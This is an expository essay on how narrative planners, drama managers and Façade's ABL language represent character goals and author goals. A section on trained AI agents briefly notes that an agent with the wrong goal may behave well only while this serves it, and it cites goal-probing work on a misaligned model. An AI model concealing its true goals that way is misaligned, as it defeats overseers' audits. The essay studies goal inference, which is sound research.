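# What interactive drama engines and narrative planners teach about representing agent goals

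## Story-generating programs and the ideas they rest on

A story-generating program makes up or steers a story while it runs, instead of playing back one that a person wrote in full beforehand. Researchers have built such programs since the 1970s for entertainment, teaching and training, and to study how people understand stories. Many use a *storyworld*, a simulated setting with characters, places, rules and possible events, from which many stories can arise.

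An *interactive drama* puts a player into a storyworld among computer-controlled characters. In Façade (2005), for example, the player visits a quarrelling couple and talks to them by typing. Nelson and Mateas (2008), in *Another Look at Search-Based Drama Management*, write that an interactive drama should let the player feel free to act and still produce a coherent and interesting story.

A *drama manager* is a program that monitors an interactive story and chooses or arranges events to give it the shape its author wants. Suppose the player kills a character who is needed later in the plot. The manager can block the killing, say by making the gun jam, or let the character die and give the role to someone else (Riedl and Bulitko, *Interactive Narrative*, 2013).

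A *storyworld authoring tool* lets a writer set all this up. In *Elsewise* (2026), the writer describes the world and the characters in ordinary language and adds rules that each pair a condition with an effect. A language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) acts as game master and steers the story towards a rule's effect whenever the rule's condition is met.

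A *narrative planner* searches for a sequence of character actions that leads to the outcome the author asked for and in which each action makes sense for the character who takes it. In the running example from *Narrative Planning* (Riedl and Young, 2010), a king, a knight and a princess are in a castle, and the planner must find a story that ends with the king dead and the princess locked in the tower.

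TALE-SPIN (1976) produced fables by working out, moment by moment, what each character should do. In the mid-1980s, Universe planned soap-opera episodes towards outcomes that a human author supplied. Laurel proposed the drama manager in 1986, and the Oz project at Carnegie Mellon University built one in the 1990s. Façade reached the public in 2005, when almost all comparable systems stayed in research laboratories. Riedl and Young's 2010 planner added the characters' intentions to the plan, and its successors added plans that fail (Glaive, 2014) and mistaken beliefs (HeadSpace, 2022).

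Later systems use language models for part of the work. In Drama Llama (2025), described in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), authors write triggers in plain language, and a language model determines when to insert the matching stage directions. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) presents Drama Llama as a direct successor to the classic planners and Façade. Work on explicit planning continues. *Polyscene* (2026) accepts a character's action only if it advances that character's objective, responds to an action aimed at the character, or starts a causal chain that ends in one of these.

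### How a planner works

Most narrative planners inherit their notation from STRIPS, a 1971 planning system. In *The Story So Far on Narrative Planning*, Cardona-Rivera, Jhala and colleagues (2024) explain the notation with a Star Wars example. Leia and Han are aboard a spaceship, and the author asks for a story that ends with Han unconscious.

A *state* is the set of facts that hold at one moment. The *initial state* here might contain four: Leia is aboard, Han is aboard, Han is conscious, and a blaster lies on the deck. The *goal* is a set of facts that must hold at the end, in this case the single fact that Han is unconscious. An *action* has a *precondition*, the facts that must hold before it can occur, and an *effect*, the facts it adds to the state and the facts it removes. Two actions are enough:

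| Action | Precondition | Adds | Removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leia picks up the blaster | Leia is aboard; the blaster lies on the deck | Leia holds the blaster | The blaster lies on the deck |
| Leia stuns Han | Leia holds the blaster; both are aboard; Han is conscious | Han is unconscious | Han is conscious |

In symbols, an action *a* can occur in a state *s* if PRE(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and it turns *s* into the new state (*s* \ DEL(*a*)) ∪ ADD(*a*). A *plan* is an ordered list of actions that leads from the initial state to a state containing the whole goal. Leia cannot stun Han at first, because the initial state does not include the fact that she holds the blaster, so the plan is for her to pick it up and then stun him.

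The planners on which Riedl and Young built find a plan by working backwards from the goal. They treat every unmet condition as a flaw and repair flaws until none remain. At the start, the only flaw is the goal itself. Adding the stunning repairs it but creates a new flaw, because Leia must be holding the blaster. Adding the pick-up repairs that, and the initial state already meets all the pick-up's conditions. For each repair, the planner records a *causal link*. For example, it records that the pick-up gives Leia the blaster she needs for the stunning. If the story also had Leia throw the blaster away, that action would threaten the link, and the planner would have to keep it from happening between the pick-up and the stunning.

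Cardona-Rivera and colleagues point to several studies in which the structure of a plan with causal links also predicted how people, on average, answered questions about the story, such as why an event happened or what made it possible.

But the plan leaves out why Leia would want to stun Han. The gap is starker in the castle example, where an ordinary planner can return a two-step story in which the princess kills the king and then locks herself in the tower. Every precondition holds and the outcome is right, but a reader has no idea what is going on. The author could forbid princesses to kill kings, but as Riedl and Young note, that would also rule out every story in which a princess kills a king in self-defense. The planner has no notion of a character acting for a reason, and its designers turned to philosophy for one.

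### Belief, desire and intention

People usually explain an action by citing a desire and a belief. For example, Leia stuns Han because she wants to stop him from doing something and believes that stunning him will stop him. Many philosophers held that an *intention* is just some combination of desires and beliefs.

*Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) argues that people settle on plans ahead of time, and that these plans coordinate their own later actions and fit them with other people's. Intentions are typically elements of such plans, so, unlike desires, they must be possible to carry out together, given what the person believes. Bratman can rationally want both to play basketball today and to finish a paper today, even though he knows there isn't time for both. It would be irrational for him to intend both, because no plan consistent with his beliefs includes the two together.

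In a second example, Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The games are hard, and he knows the machines are linked so that he cannot hit both targets. Trying for both is still sensible because it raises his chance of hitting one. If he hits the first target through skill, he hits it intentionally. Yet Bratman argues that he cannot have intended to hit it, because by symmetry he would also have intended to hit the other, and he knew he could not hit both. An observer who tries to infer intentions from behaviour therefore cannot tell exactly what an agent intended, even from a skilled, successful and deliberate action.

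Computer scientists who wanted to build agents needed something more exact. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, supplied it by stating when an agent may give up a goal. Their central notion is the *persistent goal*, which the survey page *Cohen and Levesque – intention* (1994) defines. An agent with a persistent goal wants something to become true, believes it is not true yet, and will not drop the goal until it believes either that the goal has come about or that it never will. An agent intends an action when it has a persistent goal of having believed it was about to do the action and then having done it. This wording excludes cases where the agent does the action by accident. Agents with such intentions look for means, rule out new intentions that conflict with old ones, and tend to try again after a failure.

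Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, thought this still gave intention too little importance, because Cohen and Levesque define it in terms of beliefs and goals. They made it a third basic attitude beside belief and desire, hence the initials BDI. In their model, a *goal* is a desire that the agent has chosen, that is consistent with its other goals, and that it believes it can achieve. An intention is a course of action that serves the agent's goals and that the agent has committed to.

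Their model also handles side effects. A patient may believe that having a tooth filled always hurts, and may intend to have it filled, without having pain as a goal. A list of everything an agent knowingly brings about will therefore include more than its goals.

### The intentional stance

Bratman, Cohen and Levesque, and Rao and Georgeff all describe an agent from within. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, starts from an observer who wants to predict what an object will do. The observer can take the *physical stance* and calculate from the object's makeup and the laws of physics. Often it is easier to take the *design stance* and assume that the object will do what it was designed to do, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. When the design is too complicated for that, the observer can take the *intentional stance* and treat the object as a rational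 agent. The observer works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and which desires it ought to have, then predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. A chess computer will leave your knight alone because it "knows" that taking the knight would lose it a rook.

Dennett also claims that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively *is* a believer in the fullest sense. He repeated the point in *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), where such a system counts as an intentional system "whatever its innards".

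Under this strategy, observers by default assume the desires one would expect, such as survival, comfort and freedom from pain. They need a special story before they will attribute a strange or self-harming desire. This is a fair account of what goes wrong in the castle, because the two-step plan includes no such story to explain why the princess locks herself in a tower.

Narrative planning draws on both Dennett and Bratman. Riedl and Young count a character as believable only if the audience can see it as an intentional agent, and they cite Dennett for this. To achieve this, they added to plans a structure from Bratman's tradition, a goal to which a character is committed. The combination works for fiction because the author controls both the data inside the program and the behaviour that the audience sees. Outside fiction, a system may be easy to predict from the intentional stance and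 yet contain nothing that Bratman would call an intention.

### Simulated characters or one central planner

A storyworld can produce a story in two basic ways. In a *simulation*, each character is a separate program that chooses its next action based on its own situation, and the story is whatever results. In *central planning*, one program chooses every character's actions, taking the whole story into account. Riedl and Bulitko call the extremes of these two approaches strong autonomy and strong story.

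Simulated characters have reasons for what they do, since nothing else drives them, but their actions may not form a story. In TALE-SPIN, badly chosen goals produced short and oddly shaped fables. In I-Storytelling, a later system, a poor starting arrangement could leave the characters with no conflict. A central planner can guarantee the ending, but its search can succeed without giving the characters motives, so it has to construct a motive for every action explicitly. Riedl and Young still chose central planning, aiming for a story that reads as if the characters had acted freely.

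Most interactive systems sit in between, with a drama manager over partly independent characters. Giving characters more independence need not reduce the player's agency. *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* (2026) compares several managers on Little Red Riding Hood, with 100 simulated sessions for each. A manager that stepped in only to repair dead ends raised the system's measured control over the story from 0.28 to 0.40, and the player's measured agency fell from 0.44 to 0.27. A manager that let the other characters act for themselves produced the highest player agency, 0.68, contrary to the study's prediction. This happened because the characters' actions were added to the player's moves and replaced none of them. The players were also simulated, so the study did not measure how much agency a person would feel.

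Comparisons of this kind require a program that keeps an explicit record of its world. *Analysing the Narrative Paradox through Formal Models and Properties in Interactive Narrative* (Clerc, Sallak and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures for such comparisons and notes that planners have this record by construction. AI Dungeon, a game that produces its story directly as text, has no comparable record, so an analyst would have to reconstruct the state of the world from the prose.

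### Written goals and trained goals

In a planner like Riedl and Young's, a character's goal is a line of data that anyone can read. It has the form intends(*c*, *g*), where *c* is the character and *g* is the condition the character is trying to achieve.

A trained AI agent contains no such line. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the agent's behaviour scores well. A developer can write a goal into the agent's instructions, but that does not guarantee the agent will act on it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) state in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems. Behaviour alone can mislead, because an agent may fail for lack of ability even if it has the goal, and an agent with the wrong goal may behave well for as long as that serves it.

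Their own experiment shows the difficulty on a small scale. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through a grid to a target square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target every time. Then they removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasteful moves went towards it. It is unclear whether the key was a goal of this agent or a distraction, whereas a planner's goals can be looked up.

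A goal that isn't written down may still be readable, though. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of a goal partly from Bratman and looks for goals of that kind inside a language model that writes code. From the outputs of 122 of the model's attention heads (components that carry information from earlier text forward), the researchers could put its next sub-task into words about 60% of the time at the end of the preceding line, and more than 90% of the time three tokens (short units of text) before the relevant code began. The result is impressive but narrow, because the prompt had listed those sub-tasks and the researchers knew what to look for, though they report that the method was also informative about the intentions of a misaligned model. When they cut the 122 heads off from the task description, the model still did most of its work,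 which suggests that the same information also travels by other routes.

People who deal with the goals of AI agents face three tasks. *Specifying* a goal means stating it so that the agent pursues what its designer meant, as the writer of a storyworld does for every character. *Inferring* a goal means working it out from what the agent has done, as an audience does with a character; researchers call this *goal recognition*. In a *goal audit*, someone other than the agent investigates which goals it acts on, using its behaviour, its internals, its training history or its own account of itself. For a storyworld character, an audit is little more than reading the file and checking that the program follows it. People who build story-generating programs have spent half a century stating goals explicitly and showing them to an audience. How much of that practice helps with specifying, inferring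 and auditing the goals of an agent whose goals nobody wrote down?

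## The author's goals and the characters' goals

An *author goal* is the outcome or quality that a storytelling system exists to bring about, whether or not any character wants it. A *character goal* is a state of the world that the system represents one character as wanting. In Riedl and Young's castle example, the author wants the king dead and the princess locked in the tower, but the king presumably wants to live, the princess would rather stay free, and the knight has no obvious reason to want either outcome.

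### Repairing the castle story

An ordinary planner could also have the king lock the princess in the tower and the knight kill the king, which takes no more steps than having the princess do everything herself. Readers can make sense of this plan by guessing that the princess has angered the king and that the knight is avenging her. But the planner has no record of anger or revenge, and it had no basis for choosing this plan over the other one.

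Riedl and Young's third version includes the characters' reasons for acting. The princess and the knight fall in love. The king then proposes to the princess, she refuses, he locks her in the tower, and the knight kills him. Only the last two events bring about the ending the author asked for. The proposal gives the princess something to refuse, and her refusal gives the king a reason to lock her up. The love affair explains both the refusal and the killing.

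To find the longer version, a planner could score plans by how well motivated they look and search the high scorers first. Riedl and Young thought this would help but would not be reliable, because a planner stops at the first plan that reaches the outcome, and it may find a short, senseless plan before a longer, sensible one. So they changed what counts as a finished plan. In their planner, a plan remains unfinished until every action serves some goal of the character who performs it, apart from accidents and other events that nobody intends.

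You can't infer what the characters want from the author goal. A dead king and a princess in the tower fit the story of the refused proposal, but also one in which the princess kills the king in self-defense and then hides in the tower from his guards. It is just as hard to infer the author goal from what the characters want. The king's wish to punish the princess appears halfway through the story and is gone before the end, while the author goal stays fixed throughout. The king may also fight hard for his life, which would show what he wants but not what the author wants. Riedl and Young point out that this fight is never a real contest, because the planner must produce the outcome the author specified.

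When a program doesn't separate the author's goals from the characters' goals, characters who should be enemies seem to collude to bring about the ending, or a single character behaves erratically. Riedl and Young say that none of the central planners built before theirs separated the two.

### Drama managers as optimisers

The Oz project separated the author's goals from the characters' goals by putting them in different programs. In *An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents*, Mateas describes the project's interactive dramas as virtual worlds inhabited by "believable agents", autonomous characters with rich personalities. Each character chose its own actions, using routines that covered a wide range of behaviour without much depth. A drama manager coordinated the characters, so only the manager contained the author's goals.

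Bates proposed in 1992 that such a manager could work like a chess program, and Weyhrauch built one for a 1997 dissertation. The player's "moves" are the important story events, called *plot points*, and the manager responds with moves of its own. (Façade's manager instead chooses among short scenes called beats.) Weyhrauch tested the method on a small detective story, *Tea for Three*. *Search-Based Drama Management in the Interactive Fiction Anchorhead* (Nelson and Mateas, 2005) then tested it on one day of a much larger horror story.

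In Anchorhead, the player has just arrived in a strange town where her husband has inherited a mansion. One subplot concerns a hidden safe, and another concerns a bum who knows the family's secrets. The author lists the plot points and the order that the world imposes on them. For example, the player can open the safe only after finding both the safe and its combination. The author also lists what the manager may do:

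- cause a plot point, for example by having the bum volunteer information about his past;
- hint at one, which makes it more likely;
- block one for good, for example by replacing the bookcase that hides the safe with an ordinary bookcase;
- block one for a while and unblock it later;
- end the game.

The author goal takes the form of an *evaluation function*, which gives every completed playthrough a score. The score is a weighted sum of features, V = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, where each feature *f* measures one quality and its weight *w* says how much the author cares about it. The two stories used overlapping sets of features:

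| Feature | What raises the score | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Thought flow | Successive events concern the same matter | Both |
| Activity flow, or location flow | Successive events happen in the same place | Both |
| Motivation | Earlier events give later ones a point in the player's mind | Both |
| Momentum | Certain pairs of events that build on each other occur together | *Tea for Three* |
| Options | The player has many meaningful goals open early on and fewer later | *Tea for Three* |
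| Plot mixing | The early part draws on several subplots | Anchorhead |
| Plot homing | The late part keeps to one subplot | Anchorhead |
| Choices | Many different plot points could have come next | Anchorhead |
| Manipulativity | The manager avoids interventions that the player would notice | Both |

When Nelson and Mateas returned to the subject in 2008, they stressed that the function rates the experience of playing, not the quality of the story as a story. A novel can change location in every scene without harm, but in a game, a new location at every plot point probably means that the player has been bored by walking between them.

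None of these features measures what a character wants. Even "motivation" is about the player's mind. The bum in Anchorhead fears for his life and wants a protective amulet, but the manager has him start talking about his past because this raises the expected score.

To choose a move, the manager looks ahead. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far, *a* one of the manager's possible actions (including doing nothing), and *p* the plot point that follows. The value of the situation is then

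V(*h*) = max over *a* of Σ P(*p* | *h*, *a*) · V(*h*, *a*, *p*)

where the sum runs over every plot point that could come next, and the value of a finished playthrough is its score. A chess program assumes that the opponent will pick the most damaging reply. Players of an interactive drama are not trying to ruin it, so this search, called *expectimax*, takes an average over what they might do. The model of the player is crude. Every possible plot point is equally likely, except that a hint multiplies the likelihood of the one it points to.

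Suppose the player could next find the key to a crypt, open the safe or talk to the bum, and that finding the key leads to playthroughs worth 0.8 while the other two lead to playthroughs worth 0.5. If the manager does nothing, each has a one-in-three chance and the expected score is 0.6. If the manager has the bum mention where the key is, and this makes finding it three times as likely as each alternative, the chances become 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 and the expected score rises to 0.68. Forcing the discovery would guarantee the better branch but lose points for choices and manipulativity. If that loss came to 0.15, the score would be 0.65, so the manager should hint instead.

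The number of possible futures grows exponentially with the length of the story, which makes a full search difficult. For *Tea for Three*, Weyhrauch made one feasible by exploiting symmetries, which reduced the search to a table of about 2.7 million entries. The average managed playthrough then scored at the 99th percentile of unmanaged ones. A method that needed less computation, searching one step ahead and then averaging a sample of possible continuations, reached the 97th percentile.

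Nelson and Mateas could not reproduce this on Anchorhead, where the faster search reached only the 64th percentile. When they gave the manager the power to cause, block and unblock every plot point, the scores were worse than with no manager. A full search could not have scored worse, because it could always choose to do nothing. The faster search evaluated each move as if the manager would never act again, so it did not account for the benefit of blocking an event now and unblocking it later. By 2008 Nelson and Mateas had a search that ran in the background between plot points. With the same powers, it avoided the poor playthroughs and produced many more good ones. All these tests used simulated players who acted at random apart from following hints, so they measured how well the manager optimised the function, not whether people would have enjoyed the results.

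In 2006 Roberts and colleagues, including Nelson and Mateas, objected that a powerful enough manager would force the story it rated highest on every player. They proposed aiming for a varied spread of stories instead. Two years later Nelson and Mateas argued that this didn't address the problem, because pushing players into a randomly chosen story gives them no more influence than pushing them into the best one. Both kinds of manager intervened about 15 times in an experience of 16 plot points, because the evaluation function gave "choices" only 15% of the weight. When Nelson and Mateas raised this to 50%, both managers intervened only about five times.

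### When the player threatens the plan

When a manager works from a plan, the player's actions can break that plan. Suppose the player plays the knight and kills the king as soon as he proposes. The plan needs the king alive to lock the princess in the tower, so killing him breaks a causal link. Mimesis, a planning system from 2004, checked for such breaks.

The manager can accept the killing and replan (*accommodation*), but it then needs another reason for the princess to end up in the tower. Perhaps she locks herself in to escape danger. It can also make the attack fail (*intervention*) by having the knight's sword break. Ware, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Narrative Experience Management as Story Graph Pruning*, prefer accommodation because intervention contradicts what players have learned about the rules of the world and weakens their sense that their actions matter.

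Their own method never intervenes. It starts from a *story graph*, in which each node is a complete state of the world, including what the characters believe, and each edge is an action leading from one state to another. The program then removes actions by the computer-controlled characters until each has at most one action available in any state. It never removes an action that needs only the player's consent, so whatever the player does, the program has already determined what the other characters will do.

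The test game is tiny. The player must buy medicine for a sick grandmother with a single coin, in a world of four places that also contains a merchant, a guard and a bandit. The author goal here is not an ending. Ware and colleagues wanted a game that players could always finish, characters who behaved believably, and an ending that followed from the player's own choices. They applied their rules in this order:

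| Rule | What it removes | States left |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | Actions that the character does not expect to serve any of its goals | 388.3 million |
| Shorter plan | The first step of a plan when the character has a shorter one for the same goal | 93.6 million |
| Lazy character | Actions towards a goal that the character can expect the player's own actions to serve | 58.2 million |
| Unique ending | Of two available actions, the one that closes off more endings | 52.3 million |

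Another rule resolves conflicts between a character's goals by following an order of importance that the author sets. Even for this game, the computation took several days on a machine with 1.5 terabytes of memory, and it considered only plans of up to three actions for the computer-controlled characters.

The first rule is about the characters' goals, but the third and fourth serve the author's. The merchant wants to sell the medicine and could sensibly carry it to the player's house, but he stays in the market because the author wants the player to go out and explore. In Ware and colleagues' example of the fourth rule, the bandit could get the coin either by robbing the player or by killing the player and looting the body. He robs the player, because killing the player would leave the story only one possible ending. Once the player buys a sword, robbery becomes impossible and the bandit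 attacks. A player might well conclude that the merchant is lazy and the bandit merciful, though neither trait is among their goals.

Players of the game generally reported more agency and more believable characters than players of a control version. The approach has since spread beyond entertainment. Researchers working outside entertainment tend to use the term *experience manager*, which Riedl, Stern and colleagues define as a generalisation of the drama manager. In *Intelligent De-Escalation Training via Emotion-Inspired Narrative Planning*, Fisher, Siler and Ware apply story-graph pruning to virtual-reality training for police officers, where a scenario should end badly exactly when the trainee's mistakes allow it.

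Such managers are still hard to compare because each research group tends to test on its own story. In *Designing a Modular, Scalable Benchmark for Narrative Experience Management*, Siler, Ware and colleagues (2025) propose MicroTales, a shared set of parts from which researchers can assemble test worlds of different sizes. These worlds have active characters and many kinds of action, and a manager can get stuck in a state from which it can no longer reach an acceptable ending. The researchers deliberately leave open what makes a good story, so users still have to supply an author goal. As of November 2025, the benchmark was an initial design.

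### One puppet master, many puppets

In *The Sabre Narrative Planner*, Ware and Siler describe central planning as an "omniscient, omnipotent central agent" manipulating the characters to achieve the system's goals, while the player should see separate individuals with their own goals and limited knowledge. This approach is practical because one decision maker can coordinate the whole cast without any negotiation among the characters. But it raises the question of whether characters controlled this way have goals at all.

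There is a good case that the characters don't have goals of their own. Riedl and Young's planner works backwards from the ending, so it often chooses a character's action before his motive, whereas people act because of goals they already have. For example, the planner has a knight kill the king because the king has to be dead. It may then pick one of the killing's effects as the knight's goal and look for an earlier event that could have given him that goal. If the author had asked for a different ending, the knight might have had different motives or none. Riedl and Young's test of believability is also only whether the audience sees intentions in the characters.

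But the characters' goals still limit which stories can occur. If the planner cannot find a motive for the killing, it has to abandon that plan and look for another. The goals do more in the medicine game, where a pruned story graph specifies what the bandit would do in each of millions of situations, whereas a finished plan specifies only what the knight does. The bandit's wish for the coin explains both why he robs an unarmed player and why he attacks an armed one. Dennett would accept a reliable pattern of this kind as enough for having a desire.

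Bratman would also require the character to stick to a plan. The medicine game doesn't meet this requirement because its manager uses only the current state and keeps no record of what a character was in the middle of doing. Ware and colleagues describe how the guard could pick up a second sword as the first step of one plan and then attack with the sword he already had, which makes the first step pointless. The guard has a goal, at least in Dennett's sense, but he isn't committed to any way of reaching it.

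So the puppets in a story graph have goals in a limited but real sense, and the characters in a single finished plan have a weaker claim to having them. In both cases, the character's goals determine which actions are permissible, and the author's goals help to choose among them. When several actions would have served a character equally well, as with the merchant who stays in the market, the chosen action is a poor guide to the character's goals but is evidence about the author's. The same difficulty may also arise with the personas that AI systems adopt.

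## Goals as running behaviours in Façade

In the medicine game, the bandit's goal is a state of the world in which he has the coin. Grace and Trip, the married couple in Façade, instead have goals that are things to do, such as opening the door or offering a drink, and the program contains instructions for doing them.

In Façade, Grace and Trip are a couple in their early thirties whose marriage is close to collapse, and the player is an old college friend they have invited over for drinks. The player can walk around the apartment, pick things up, hug or kiss the hosts, and type anything, and the hosts answer in recorded speech. Mateas and Stern explain in *Structuring Content in the Façade Interactive Drama Architecture* that most of this interaction amounts to a set of "social games" with hidden scores. Early on, Grace and Trip interpret whatever the player types as siding with one of them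 against the other. Touchy subjects such as sex and divorce bring out more of the couple's history each time they come up. Later, counters track how far each of them has come to understand their own problems. After about 20 minutes, the final scores determine which of five endings plays.

### How ABL runs a goal

The characters run on A Behavior Language (ABL), which Mateas and Stern (2002) describe in *A Behavior Language for Story-based Believable Agents*. ABL extends Hap, the language Loyall designed for the Oz project's believable agents. In both languages, a goal is a name, sometimes with values attached, that calls for a *behaviour*, a set of steps the author has written under that name. A step can be a bodily action, a small calculation, a wait, or a further goal (a *subgoal*).

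Mateas and Stern's first example is a host whose goal is to answer the door. The host's behaviour is to wait for a knock, sigh, open the door and greet the guest. Opening the door is a subgoal with two behaviours, each with a precondition that the program checks against the character's memory. In the first, which applies only when the host is far from the door, the host shouts for the guest to come in. In the second, which applies whenever someone has knocked, the host walks over. If both apply, the program chooses the one the author marked as more specific, so a distant host shouts.

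Two more tests run continuously while the host is shouting. A *success test* ends a step successfully as soon as its condition is true, here when the door is open. A *context condition* must stay true or the whole behaviour fails. The host's sets a ten-second limit. If the guest hasn't come in by then, the shouting fails, and the failure passes up to the subgoal of opening the door. That subgoal still has an untried behaviour, so the host walks to the door instead.

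This is resourceful only in a limited sense, because ABL picks from methods that an author wrote beforehand. A narrative planner instead searches for a way to bring about a condition.

At any moment the *active behaviour tree* holds every goal the character is pursuing, the behaviour chosen for each, and the subgoals below that. Branches grow when the program picks a behaviour and disappear when the behaviour succeeds or fails. The tips of the branches are the steps available now. Mateas's doctoral thesis, *Interactive Drama, Art and Artificial Intelligence* (2002), describes the cycle that Hap repeats and that ABL largely keeps. The program deals with actions that have just finished, rechecks the continuous tests, and then chooses the step with the highest priority. If several steps tie, it prefers the branch it was already working on, and after that it picks at random. The preference for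 the current branch keeps characters from switching constantly between activities and gives them a little of the persistence that Bratman expects of intentions, though it applies only when priorities are equal.

ABL also has *meta-behaviours*, which can inspect the tree and change it. A meta-behaviour can make another goal succeed, fail or pause, or change its priority. Façade depends on meta-behaviours whenever the player interrupts.

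### A question at the door

When the player arrives, Trip has three goals, which are to greet the player, yell for Grace, and invite the player in, in that order. *Handlers*, meta-behaviours that each wait for one kind of player action, run alongside these goals. The real scene has about 50 handlers. Suppose the player types "Where is Grace?" while Trip is still greeting them. In the simplified code that Mateas and Stern print, the exchange runs as follows.

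| In Trip's active behaviour tree | What the player sees and hears |
|---|---|
| The greeting goal is running, and the other two goals are waiting | Trip says how glad he is that the player could make it |
| Language rules classify the typed text as a reference to Grace and put this in Trip's memory, where it meets a handler's success test | The player's words appear on the screen |
| The handler checks that Trip isn't already yelling for Grace, then makes the greeting goal fail | Trip breaks off with something like "Grace? Uh, yeah" |
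| The handler finds the yelling goal still in the tree, marks it as satisfied, and starts a copy of its own | Trip yells for Grace to come out |
| The handler resets, and the greeting goal restarts, as it does after any failure | Trip returns to his greeting |
| The yelling goal is off the list, so the last goal runs | Trip invites the player in |

If the player asks while Trip is yelling, he ignores the question. If the player asks afterwards, he replies that she's coming and that he doesn't know where she's hiding.

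The tree contains an instruction to yell, although a player will naturally think that Trip wants his wife, Grace, to join them. The handler marks the yelling goal as satisfied just before Trip yells, because "satisfied" means only that the goal has been removed from the tree. The goal would succeed in the same way if Grace never appeared.

Researchers who build agents call a goal *declarative* when it names a state to be reached, such as "the king is dead", and *procedural* when it names something to do, such as "yell for Grace". An agent can reach a declarative goal by any route, including one that nobody foresaw, and can check afterwards whether it got there. A procedural goal is over when the activity is over. A goal can also mix the two, as when the success test on the open door makes the host stop shouting once the door is open. But the program uses that state only to tell when to stop,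 and doesn't work backward from it to find ways of opening the door.

ABL matches goal names without interpreting them, so a name doesn't show what its goal is for. If a programmer replaced "offer a drink" with "save the marriage" throughout the code, Grace and Trip would behave exactly as before. Anyone auditing such a program has to read the behaviours as well as the list of goals.

### Goals that two characters share

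Before ABL, the Oz project's characters coordinated by watching one another, which could go wrong. Mateas describes the Woggles, simple animated creatures that could play follow-the-leader but kept no record that they were playing together. If something distracted the follower for too long, the leader gave up and did something else. The follower then came back to the game and copied every jump of a creature that was no longer leading it.

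A *joint goal* supplies that record. When Trip takes up the joint goal of offering the player a drink, his program sends the intention to Grace's program, which checks whether she has a joint behaviour with the same name whose precondition holds. If she does, her program returns the same intention, both sides confirm, and the two characters start together. If she doesn't, the joint attempt fails and Trip may fall back on offering the drink alone. The programs exchange messages in the same way when either character succeeds, fails or has to pause, so neither can continue a shared activity that the other has left. Mateas relates this to work on teams of agents, including Cohen and Levesque's 1991 theory of joint intentions.

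Two characters can run very different behaviours under the same goal name. Trip offers beer or wine, then boasts about his martinis. Grace smiles at the player, frowns at Trip, rolls her eyes, and remarks that he has just bought fancy cocktail shakers and is always looking for a chance to show them off. Most people would conclude that Trip wants to impress the guest and Grace wants to embarrass him, but in both trees the goal is to offer a drink. The remark about the shakers is also a joint goal, so Trip's program has to accept it before the mockery can start.

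### Beats

In the theory of dramatic writing, a *beat* is the smallest unit of action that changes something that matters in the story, such as trust or hope. Façade's beats are larger. Each lasts about a minute and contains 10 to 100 exchanges of one to five lines. Each exchange has several versions, written and recorded for different moods.

Mateas and Stern describe the usual order of a beat in *Integrating Plot, Character and Natural Language Processing in the Interactive Drama Façade*. The characters bring up a subject, put the player in an awkward position over it, wait for a reaction, and respond to what the player did or didn't do. Reactions to other subjects can come between these steps. If the player mentions divorce while Trip is fixing drinks, the couple talk briefly about divorce and then return to the drinks. If the player keeps refusing to take part, the beat may abort.

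Each beat also has its own rules for interpreting what the player does. Wardrip-Fruin (2008) points out in *EP 8.5* that thanking Trip for suggesting a cocktail means the same as agreeing with him. But when Grace criticises her own decorating, thanking her and agreeing with her call for different replies.

When a beat finishes or aborts, the drama manager picks another:

1. It takes the unused beats and discards those whose preconditions don't hold.
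2. It keeps only the beats in the highest priority tier.
3. It scores each by how well its effect on the story's tension fits a curve that the authors drew in advance.
4. It multiplies each score by a weight, which can depend on what has happened so far.
5. It draws one beat at random, with chances in proportion to the results.

For the third step, let *T* be the current tension, *T\** the level that the present stretch of the curve should reach, and *n* the number of beats left in that stretch. The ideal next change is *s* = (*T\** − *T*)/*n*. A beat that would change the tension by *d* gets the score

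1 / e^|*s* − *d*|

so a perfect fit scores 1 and the score shrinks as the beat overshoots or undershoots. Say the tension is 2 and should reach 5 in three beats, which makes the ideal change +1. A quarrel that raises tension by 1 scores 1, a chat that leaves it alone scores about 0.37, and a bombshell that raises it by 3 scores about 0.14. With equal weights, their chances are 67%, 24% and 9%. If the player has already brought up the subject of the chat, and this doubles its weight, its chance rises to 39%.

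This manager selects a beat that suits the tension curve now, without searching through possible futures as the managers that Nelson and Mateas tested on Anchorhead do. When Grace starts an argument about the decorating, it is not because she decided to, but because the argument's preconditions hold, the story is due for more tension, and the random draw selects it.

The method works best with many beats to choose from. Mateas and Stern expected a pool of about 200. The finished Façade has 27, and a player meets about 15 of them in one session. Mateas and Stern concede that they gave players far less influence over the overall plot than they had hoped. Writing the exchanges was slow, and they had put most of that effort into making the characters responsive from one moment to the next.

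### Weak autonomy

Mateas calls Grace and Trip "weakly autonomous" because the set of behaviours available to them changes with every beat. Most of their higher goals belong to the beats, while the characters keep a library of small skills, such as walking, gesturing and making facial expressions. Without the drama manager, Grace and Trip would do little or nothing. On a scale from 0 for fully independent characters to 100 for complete central control, Mateas puts Façade at about 70 and the earlier Oz work at about 30.

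There are exceptions, such as when Trip keeps mixing and sipping drinks across several beats or fiddles compulsively with an advice ball. These long-running activities make up only about 1% of the recorded exchanges, but they do a lot to make the characters look intelligent.

Mateas objects to stronger autonomy on practical grounds. A character with a full set of private goals may react in surprising ways when a drama manager gives it another, because the new goal has to compete with everything already in its tree. The manager would then need to edit the tree directly, and the character's independence would be mostly a hindrance. Mateas also thinks strong autonomy misdescribes a scene in which two characters argue so that a secret can come out. He sees their real goal as conspiring to reveal the secret.

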